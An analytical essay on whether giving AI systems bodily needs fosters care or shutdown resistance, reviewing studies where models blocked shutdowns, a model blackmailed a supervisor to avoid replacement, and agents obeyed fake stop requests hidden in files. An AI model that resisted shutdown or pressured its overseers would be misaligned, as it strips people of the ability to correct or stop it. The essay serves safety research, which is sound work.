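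In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave language models a simulated need to survive and then a simulated conscience. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each could take power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Nearly half of the 11 models made more harmful choices when power was scarce. The researchers then added a "guilt" score that rose when an agent used the grid and a "satisfaction" score that rose when it helped another. Once a score was high enough, the program described the feeling to the model in words. This cut harmful choices by up to 54%, even though the models had no bodies. But they had read a great deal about guilt, so the description may simply have reminded them of the rules.

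Being vulnerable, feeling for others and acting well are different things that are easily confused in this debate. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI must be both vulnerable and fully empathic to prevent "sociopathic" robots. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college explains the comparison on its website by saying that sociopaths feel little concern for others' pain and AI feels none. But human sociopaths have bodies, can be hurt and, as the same page notes, fear the consequences for themselves. This is evidence that vulnerability without empathy is not enough to make an agent treat others well.

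A body might still help an agent to understand what others need, even if it doesn't make the agent care. In a further experiment by Yoshida and Man, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to estimate the Partner's. In the row of five positions, pairs with full empathy survived for 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average when the Possessor had learned to read expressions, and for 1,100 to 1,200 when it had not. Without coupling, pairs lasted only 300 to 370 steps, close to the 333 or so that a Partner would last if it started at its set point and never ate.

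### Would the care extend to people?

The Possessor could read its Partner's expressions because both agents produced them in exactly the same way. A robot and a person express their states differently. A robot does not frown when its battery is low, so its own experience of low batteries will not help it recognise a hungry child. It could instead learn from photographs, medical records and people's own accounts, but so could a system with no body.

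Human needs also have different set points from a robot's. Suppose a robot's electronics work best at 10°C, and it assumes that a patient's body does too. If it measures drive as the squared distance from the set point, it assigns a drive of 121 to a patient in a comfortable room at 21°C, and opens the windows in winter. Stronger coupling would strengthen this response. To care for the patient properly, the robot needs an accurate account of human needs, which its designers would have to get from medicine.

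Not everything people want is a need of this kind. Someone fasting for religious reasons is hungry but does not want food. A coupled robot that followed the formula would keep offering her food, and might feed her without her knowledge. Designers could add a term for her wishes, but then much of the good behaviour would come from that term rather than from the coupling.

The formula also rewards the robot for any action that lowers the patient's drive. A strong painkiller may lower the measured distress of a patient with a broken leg sooner than setting the bone. A robot that estimates distress from faces could improve its own state by turning its camera away. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, notes that people who feel another's pain sometimes act to reduce their own discomfort instead of helping, and that such empathy can favour members of one's own group. Yoshida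 and Man's agents could not look away or fake an expression.

Designers also have to decide what drive value to assign to someone who has died. If it is zero, the death of a patient in severe pain improves the robot's state. This problem never arose in the simulations, because a death ended the run.

When a robot cares for several people, someone must choose how much weight to give each of them. A care robot that weights all residents equally might neglect the one whose family is paying for it, but if it gives her more weight, it might take another resident's blanket for her. Yang and colleagues found no objective basis for choosing such weights even in their much simpler grid, where only two people mattered.

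### Could a machine with needs suffer?

If such a robot felt its needs, building it could harm the robot itself. With this danger in mind, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in *Artificial suffering* (2021) a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create a conscious machine or knowingly risks creating one. He would have researchers gradually replace the ban with more precise rules as the evidence improved.

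Coupling makes the concern more serious. If a hospice robot cares for ten patients, each with a drive of 2.996, and the coupling weight is 0.5, their distress adds about 15 to the robot's drive. That is five times what its own hunger would add, and in a hospice the robot can often do little to reduce it. The number of agents matters too, because a company can copy software. Even in Yoshida and Man's small study, one training run on the open field took 20 million steps, and the agents learned by going hungry. There is no sign that networks that small feel anything, but the same method applied to a conscious system would cause a great deal of suffering before the system was ready to help anyone.

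*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's case as unsound and traces it to a category error. Another reply is that machines might be conscious but would not have to suffer. Chella reports that Metzinger himself, and separately Agarwal and Edelman, have discussed conscious systems that limit suffering through experiences like those of Buddhist meditation. This reply is hard to reconcile with the case for embodied care, since a robot that had learned not to mind its own distress might not mind its patients' distress either.

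In these simulations, both affective coupling and an agent's own drive needed only functional affect. This suggests that designers could reduce the risk of accidentally producing felt distress by leaving out the agent's own hunger and keeping only the term for its partner's hunger. In the food-sharing world, that would also remove the Possessor's only reason to eat first.

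## Does a built-in need to survive make an agent resist being switched off?

An agent with a built-in need to survive, such as hunger, has a reason to avoid being switched off, but so does an agent with an unfinished task, because it can't finish the task once it is off. An embodied agent could have both reasons, and designers would need a different remedy for each.

### Staying on as a means and as an end

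A robot that has to water the plants on Friday must be switched on that day, so staying on is an instrumental goal for it. Stephen Omohundro made an early form of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists him among the sources of a thesis now basic to AI safety research, that some intermediate aims are useful to a capable agent across a wide range of final goals. Another such aim is keeping its present goals. If a technician reprograms the robot to ignore the plants, the plants will die just as if she had switched it off, so the robot has a reason to prevent reprogramming too.

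Some researchers want machines to have survival as a goal in itself. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) calls this "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself. Sims argues that living things organise all their other tasks around maintaining themselves. To show what AI lacks, he imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. To have self-concern, a system only has to measure its own condition and correct it after a disturbance. It doesn't need beliefs or desires about itself.

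If a second robot is ready to take over the watering, a robot that stays on only to keep the plants watered has no reason to resist being switched off, because the plants will get their water anyway. The same is true once the job is finished. A robot with survival as a goal in itself has a reason to resist in both cases.

### LeCun and the coffee robot

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. LeCun posted the article online, which started a discussion among several well-known researchers that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

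The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In the exchange as copied on the French blog Parlons Futur, he says the robot has no emotions, desire for power or survival instinct, and calls his point "a simple mathematical observation". Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen, and it can disable the switch with no downside. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 99% if it leaves the switch alone and 100% if it disables it, so the best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the switch.

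The result depends on the assumption that the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch. If disabling it takes long enough to make the coffee 2% less valuable, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. A penalty for touching the switch would work too, but the designers would also have to think of other ways the robot could prevent a shutdown, such as locking the kitchen door.

LeCun and Zador's claim that no survival instinct will appear by itself is therefore compatible with Russell's claim that a robot doesn't need one to resist being switched off. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, takes LeCun's side and notes how often science fiction gives AI a humanlike drive to survive. The summary in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* adds that a properly designed AI has conditional goals that people control from outside.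 That may be true of a coffee robot with a good penalty for interfering with its switch, but it is little reassurance about self-concerned machines, whose designers would deliberately build in the drive that LeCun and Zador say AI lacks.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout) later complained that the participants were arguing about the wrong thing. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an agent will learn to seek it, given the environment and what people believe about the agent's goals. Turner had already tried to work out the first probability mathematically.

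### How many goals favour staying on?

A hypothetical robot can either let someone switch it off permanently or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Its reward depends only on which of these four end states it reaches. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and each gives the robot a different goal. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them. For the other 18, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms instead of three, being off would be best for only one goal in a hundred.

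Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this. They consider every way of reshuffling any reward function's values among the states of the world. If the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and could remain in at least two states other than "off", more of the reshuffled versions make it optimal to end up outside the "off" state than in it. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid being killed by the ghosts, even if those functions have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

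They also define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) · E[ *V**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*) ]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there, and *V** is the most reward it could collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by *γ*. E is the average over goals drawn from some distribution. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the single state it stays in. Power rises with the number of states an agent can choose from, because the best of their rewards is higher on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, and one with three to choose from approaches 3/4 as *γ* approaches 1.

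The theorems make the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of them, and that it follows an optimal policy. Real learned policies are seldom optimal. A second theorem covers agents that discount future rewards, but it requires a symmetry between the agent's options that is harder to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to policies that are suboptimal by a limited amount.

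Power is also not always worth seeking. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. Their argument also applies only to permanent shutdown, because a robot that expects someone to switch it back on in the morning keeps most of its options.

The hardest step in the argument is going from "most reward functions" to the ones engineers write. The theorems count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, but engineers don't pick rewards at random, and they could choose one of the minority that make shutdown acceptable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But an engineer who builds in a need to survive is choosing a reward that ranks being off near the bottom,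 so the fact that other rewards make shutdown acceptable is no reassurance about that robot.

### What a hunger-based reward implies

Keramati and Gutkin devised their 2014 formula for homeostatic rewards to explain how animals learn. The effect of these rewards on an agent's response to an off switch, described below, is a deduction from that formula, not a result they published.

In that formula, an agent earns β(*Dₜ* − *Dₜ₊₁*) at each step, where *D* is its drive, the distance of its internal state from the preferred values. Adding up all the future rewards, with a discount of *γ* per step, gives

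β[ *D₀* − (1 − *γ*)(*D₁* + *γD₂* + *γ*²*D₃* + … ) ]

The weights on the future drives, 1 − *γ*, (1 − *γ*)*γ* and so on, add up to 1. The value of staying on is therefore β times the difference between the agent's drive now and a weighted average of its future drives.

Suppose that being off brings no reward and that β is 1. A satisfied agent gains nothing by staying on, because its drive is already zero and cannot fall any lower. A hungry agent can gain at most its present drive. The table uses the robot from the earlier example, with an energy set point of 10 and a drive equal to the squared distance from it. The table shows the most reward the robot would give up to stay on, first if being off brings no reward and then if the designers add a penalty of 50 for dying that also applies to shutdown.

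| Energy | Drive | Most it would pay if being off earns 0 | Most it would pay if being off costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 54 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 66 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 86 |

Without the penalty, the robot has a reason to delay shutdown only until it has eaten. If its designers deduct 10 points for blocking the switch, it will leave the switch alone at an energy level of 8, but may block it at 4. Operators could deal with this by feeding the robot before switching it off.

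Even a fully charged robot may prefer to be off, because its energy will run down and it can expect some hunger later. If its weighted average drive will be 1, staying on is worth −1, and it would give up as much as 1 in reward to have someone press the switch. A care robot with this reward might switch itself off soon after recharging.

Designers might therefore add a penalty for dying. But a penalty of 50 gives even a satisfied robot a strong reason to keep people away from its switch. This is true even if the robot can only delay shutdown. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, postponing the penalty by 100 steps reduces its discounted size from 50 to about 18, so the robot gains about 32 from the delay alone.

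The designers could instead penalise the robot for a flat battery but not for being switched off. The robot would then have no extra reason to resist its operators, but it would have a new reason to switch itself off whenever its battery was about to run out. This could be the right behaviour for a cleaning robot, but it would be much worse for a robot holding up a patient.

Another common way to represent needs is to set the agent's reward at each step to −*D*, which penalizes it for being hungry instead of rewarding it for becoming less hungry. This leads to nearly the opposite result. With an average drive of 1 and a *γ* of 0.99, staying on forever is worth −100. If being off gives zero reward, this agent always does at least as well by being off, and the hungrier it expects to be, the more it gains from shutdown. A total penalty of 100 for being off would make it indifferent. With that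 penalty, the robot would resist shutdown if it moved to a home with more chargers and its average drive fell to 0.5, and it would seek shutdown if its battery aged and the average rose to 2.

The two rewards describe the same need and lead to the same eating habits. Whether a need makes an agent resist being switched off therefore depends largely on how the designers score being off. To make an agent protect its own life, they have to score death below what it expects from staying on. Unless they distinguish shutdown from death, this also gives the agent a reason to resist when they try to switch it off.

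Removing the robot's own hunger and leaving only its concern for a patient would only partly solve the problem. If the patient's drive is 36 and the robot gives it half weight, the robot can gain up to 18 by staying on until she has eaten. Many operators might welcome that delay, but not if they are trying to switch the robot off because it is feeding her the wrong thing.

### Empowerment and the person at the switch

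An agent that maximises empowerment, its control over what happens next, will avoid death, which Christov-Moore and colleagues count as an advantage. But an operator who can switch the agent off also reduces its empowerment, even before she uses the switch. The following values are calculated from the definition for a robot that has one action to take.

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| The robot can bring about any of four outcomes | 2 bits |
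| An operator switches it off at random a quarter of the time before it can act | 1.5 bits |
| An operator switches it off only if it attempts either of two forbidden outcomes | 1.58 bits |
| Nobody can switch it off, and it also controls a door that can be open or shut | 3 bits |
| It is off | 0 bits |

In the third row, the operator does her job perfectly, and the robot would still gain 0.42 bits by disabling the switch. While the switch works, the robot can bring about only three results, and one of them is being switched off. The gain would be larger if the measure covered more future steps, because being switched off would also remove all the robot's later options.

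The measure rewards control for the same reason it rewards survival. Taking over the door adds one bit, even if the robot has no use for the door and other people need it. Taking control of the operator's decisions would add more.

A robot that looked only a moment ahead would be less likely to interfere with someone walking towards its switch. But the argument that embodied agents will care for others assumes that they plan far ahead, since other people's help may not matter for years. The long horizon meant to produce care also gives the robot more reason to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues object that any choice of horizon is arbitrary, and show that in some worlds the measure keeps rising and falling as the horizon grows, depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

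A designer could have the robot maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Turner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this produced helpful behaviour. A working off switch gives a person a way to change what happens, so such a robot has a reason to keep it working. It might still ignore people whose empowerment it doesn't count, as the assistant in Yang and colleagues' grid ignored the bystander.

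### Needs that can be satisfied

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, thinks homeostasis makes agents safer. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he contrasts homeostatic agents with agents whose goal is always to get more of something, such as paperclips. A homeostatic agent has several needs to balance, each with an upper limit, so it gains little from pushing any one to an extreme. When all its needs are near their targets, it can remain idle.

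Pihlakas expects such an agent to accept correction too. Its designers would build it to assume that its targets may change, so it would have less reason to plan far ahead or defend its current targets. He would also give it the goals of being agreeable and not harming its operators, and let it offer a few honest counterarguments before complying. Because people may come to depend on a system too heavily to turn it off, he suggests that operators could slow it down gradually.

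Pihlakas's example is an agent that must make 100 paperclips and then stops. That task ends, but an agent that must keep its energy near 10 has to keep eating for as long as it exists. It can therefore be idle after a meal and still have a reason to guard its future food. The deduction from Keramati and Gutkin's formula supports Pihlakas to the extent that a satisfied agent gains nothing by staying on, provided that being off carries no penalty.

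A reader of the post raised another difficulty. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is too lazy to build a fortress around it. It could copy its program, remove the laziness and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that homeostasis was necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. He disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the original agent, since it would be responsible for what the copy did. He also thought that an agent with many needs would notice when the fortress interfered with them. These replies are reasonable for an agent that already accepts such responsibility, but they leave open how to train one.

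*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue a bounded goal, using two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest test, a model had to keep one number near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and consuming raised the number. Each unit consumed earned one point, but whenever the number was more than ten away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded, and consumed nothing when they needed to wait.

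With two independent numbers to control, both models sometimes consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their target of 100 for the first few steps. It then began to overconsume the second, and later raised the amount it consumed by five units at a time. After 100 steps that number was 10,978 above its target. Near the end, consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was more than 100,000. In another run the model did well for about 40 steps before the second number began to climb, eventually to more than 200 above the target.

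Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times per test and published examples of failure, not overall success rates, so we can't tell how common such extreme runs were. They suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, or fallen back on maximising when unsure. The models had learned their general habits before the tests and received the targets as instructions. The results show that writing a limit into a goal does not guarantee that a model will respect it. They don't show how an agent would behave if its whole training had rewarded it for staying within limits, and nobody in the tests tried to switch a model off.

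### Could shutdown count as rest?

People don't usually resist going to sleep, because they expect to wake up. Designers might get a similar result by freezing a robot's drive while it is off and restarting it reliably. A robot with a drive of 4 would then lose very little from a pause, and one with a drive of zero would lose nothing. For example, if the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, a ten-step pause delays a gain of at most 4, which lowers the value of that gain by at most about 0.38.

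The operators would have to keep the battery charged during the pause, or the robot would wake up with less charge than before. They would also need a different arrangement for scrapping a robot. If some shutdowns were permanent, a capable robot could learn which ones, and if the operators disguised a permanent shutdown as a pause, it might learn not to trust pauses.

Treating shutdown as rest also fits badly with the kind of mortality that embodied care is supposed to require. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe death as infinitely irreversible, and they want agents to be cautious about anything that cannot be undone. An agent that saw shutdown as death would be most cautious about letting anyone switch it off.

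### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed a different remedy in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot's only goal is to satisfy one person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a care robot could move a resident's bed. It estimates a 60% chance that the move is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and she stops it whenever the move would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let her control the switch, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

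This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the move is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5. The person may also make mistakes, and if she chooses wrongly more than 5% of the time, the confident robot does better to ignore her. The robot that was only 60% sure would still wait unless she was wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that learned quickly about its owner could therefore become confident and lose its reason to listen to her, even if what it had learned was wrong.

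A built-in need to survive can make the first robot act without waiting for the resident's decision. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that she will switch it off. Suppose the robot would also gain an amount equal to its present drive by staying on, measured on the same scale as her benefit. Waiting still adds 4 to her expected benefit, but it now reduces the robot's expected gain by 0.4 times its drive, so the robot stops waiting when its drive exceeds 10. At an energy level of 8 the drive is 4 and the robot waits, but at a level of 4 the drive is 36 and it moves the bed without giving her a say. A penalty of 50 for being off would make it do so even when fully charged.

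A robot's need to survive therefore counteracts its uncertainty about human wishes, which would otherwise make it more willing to be switched off. Designers could try to keep the need weak compared with the benefit of listening to humans, but a need strong enough to keep a robot alive in a dangerous place may outweigh that benefit.

### Would a vulnerable agent accept correction?

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but suggest that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share people's priorities. They offer no experiment to support this, and the simulations they cite, in which agents feed each other, did not include an operator who could switch the agents off.

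This view has some merit, because an agent that needs repairs depends on whoever provides them. A care-home robot has a practical reason to accept its technicians' corrections if only they can replace its battery and they refuse to service robots that disobey. A program that can copy itself to another computer doesn't have this reason.

But two parties that both need safety can still have different interests in a particular decision. A robot and a technician may both want the building's power to stay on and still disagree about whether she should erase the robot's memory. Depending on technicians also gives the robot a motive to find its own supply of batteries, and an agent that maximises empowerment would gain by doing so even if the technicians had always treated it well.

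The technicians have the least influence over a robot when they most need it. They can offer the robot a new battery in exchange for letting them correct a small fault, but if the fault is so serious that they have decided to scrap the robot, they have nothing to offer.

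## What have tests found about self-preservation in current AI systems?

Engineers have not given today's language models a need to survive. But in tests since 2025, some models have blocked a shutdown, threatened the person who planned one, or abandoned a task that would have killed the character they controlled. Most of these tests used software with no body. Researchers disagree mainly about the cause. The models may have been trying to finish their tasks, imitating what people write about survival, or acting on a preference for survival learned in training.

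### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported the best-known experiment in 2025 and published a later version in 2026. They asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

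In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction explained that shutdown came first even if it interrupted a task, and 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other order. Schlatter and colleagues also varied where in the prompt the instruction appeared, which may be why *Existential Indifference* gives a higher maximum, 97%, for models explicitly instructed not to interfere.

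Thorstad considers this weak evidence that people would be unable to stop a dangerous AI. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from one task in one study, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could even count against widespread resistance. This is reasonable for the trials that included an instruction about shutdown, but without one, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Someone who gives an agent a job may not think to mention shutdown.

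### Were the instructions ambiguous?

In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had simply received conflicting orders. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each of several conditions. They scored more strictly than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first.

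| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, no instruction about it | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown outranks the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

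OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning often mentioned that the notice might be part of the puzzle. This happened in a third of failures without an advance instruction and 89% of failures with one.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against a drive to survive, since such a drive would persist after the maths was done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that all five rows would still fit a mild preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions. They also found that Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, so a slightly different wording can bring the resistance back.

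Palisade's researchers agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their task, and said they had never claimed otherwise. How worrying this is remains in dispute. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some maths is behaving like Russell's coffee robot, which needed no survival instinct to disable its switch. If models reliably obey a priority stated in plain language, operators have a simple remedy. But operators have to think of each case in advance, and an instruction about shutdown may not stop an agent from interfering with them in other ways.

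### Threats of replacement

An unfinished task is a less convincing explanation for Claude 4's behavior in an Anthropic experiment. Thorstad recounts that the model had access to invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's researchers then tried a version in which the models had no explicit goal and the replacement system had the same priorities as the old one. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others expressed doubt that the replacement had the same priorities. The researchers could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up. The emails also resembled the start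 of a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and a villain, so a model that continues stories in familiar ways might produce blackmail without caring about its own future.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a test in which a language model managed a company's financial data and would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. Most of the models tested turned to risky methods, at least in their private reasoning, and some acted harmfully. Here too the motive is unclear, because a model whose only goal was to make the company look successful might have done the same things.

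### Language models that can starve

The closest test of bodily stakes in language models is Masumori and Ikegami's simulated world, where three of the eight models often attacked a starving neighbour. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that moving used two units of energy, staying still used one and running out meant death, but did not tell them to survive.

In another test, an agent received instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poisoned area that, according to the prompt, would soon kill any agent that entered it.

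| Model | Obeyed when the route was safe | Obeyed when it was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o stopped or turned aside about 11 times per run near the poison, but never on the safe route. Each model again seems to have had only six runs, judging by the percentages, so 33% probably means two of them.

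Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models absorb survival habits from human writing, and warn that the problem may grow as models become more sophisticated. Their results give the warning little support, because three of the larger models walked into the poison as instructed. An agent that holds back may also be following its orders sensibly, since a dead agent cannot collect treasure. A better test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure before it died, so that refusing would protect only the agent.

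The agents' writing shows some sign of imitation. One agent with plenty of energy wrote that it was gathering food to "maintain colony viability", although the prompt did not mention a colony. It presumably picked up the phrase from writing about insects or space settlers.

The agents in this simulation also had less at stake than those in Yoshida and Man's simulations, where agents learned what to do by going hungry. The language models here had already finished training, and their hunger was only a number in a prompt. When a character died, it was removed from the simulation, but the model stayed the same.

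### Tests on physical robots

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog with a camera and had to patrol a room containing a red button that would shut the dog down. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this behavior less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

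Ten trials are too few for a reliable estimate. Three cases in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical robot may have behaved just like the simulated one. The dog also had a patrol to complete, which makes this test as ambiguous as the maths problems. The test does show that the behaviour can carry over to a physical robot, but a body isn't necessary for it, since models that only typed commands had already resisted shutdown.

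*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) tested how well language models could run a small wheeled robot in an office. While Andon Labs was developing the test, the robot's charging dock malfunctioned with the battery at 19%. The software repeatedly prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock, and every attempt failed. The model began writing pages of melodrama, including a mock therapy session, a musical about docking, and the line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", spoken by the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

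This anecdote involves one robot on one occasion. The team could not reproduce it with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The original model did not harm anyone or try to stop a person from switching it off. Its jokes and film quotations look much more like imitation of stories about robots than an effective attempt to recharge.

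The incident led Sharrock and colleagues to deliberately put robots under pressure. They made a model believe its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger if it shared confidential information from a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without realising it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but gave the laptop's exact location. The team published only one exchange with each model and no comparison with a fully charged robot, so these cases do not show that the threat of losing power changed either model's behaviour.

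### Have the rates fallen?

The largest test of newer models is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work, such as a direct order, a production emergency or a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator. The study tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

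Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those on real conversations between developers and a coding agent. Biyani and colleagues also ran the software-bug and command-line tests without the signature check. In another test, they hid fake stop requests, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files that the agents read while working. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

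| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

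Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests to stop when it couldn't verify them, but complied every time when it could. It also ignored all but one of the fake requests. This looks more like caution about orders from strangers than self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when asked, but anyone who could add a sentence to a file could usually stop it too, so a low rate of shutdown resistance doesn't always mean an agent is safe.

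Caution cannot explain every failure, because in the developer conversations 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

These rates are far below the 88% to 95% that Schlatter and colleagues found, but the tests differ. The earlier models could keep working by interfering with a shutdown mechanism, while the newer ones only had to respond to a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score in their test. The closest comparison is with the 2025 trials that told models to allow shutdown, in which GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and Grok 4 resisted 72% of the time. Their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, rarely disobeyed in 2026 when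 they could check the request. Rates may well have fallen for the Grok models, but confirming this would require running the same test on both generations.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the bug-fixing and command-line tests and 0.79 for the developer conversations, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The more realistic tests did not have consistently higher rates of disobedience, which is mildly reassuring, although the tests also differed in their software and scoring.

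### Can training create a wish to survive?

Developers can teach a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving, in one case because shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The trained behaviour carried over. However, in one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its survival without refusing or deceiving anyone, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model would block a shutdown.

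A model might also learn to resist shutdown by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. They found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, for eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets picked out the side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

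Ye and colleagues searched for harmful datasets, so their total does not show how often developers produce one unintentionally. A dataset could also qualify by raising the behaviour only somewhat above its normal rate. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a model has no preference for survival just because nobody meant to give it one.

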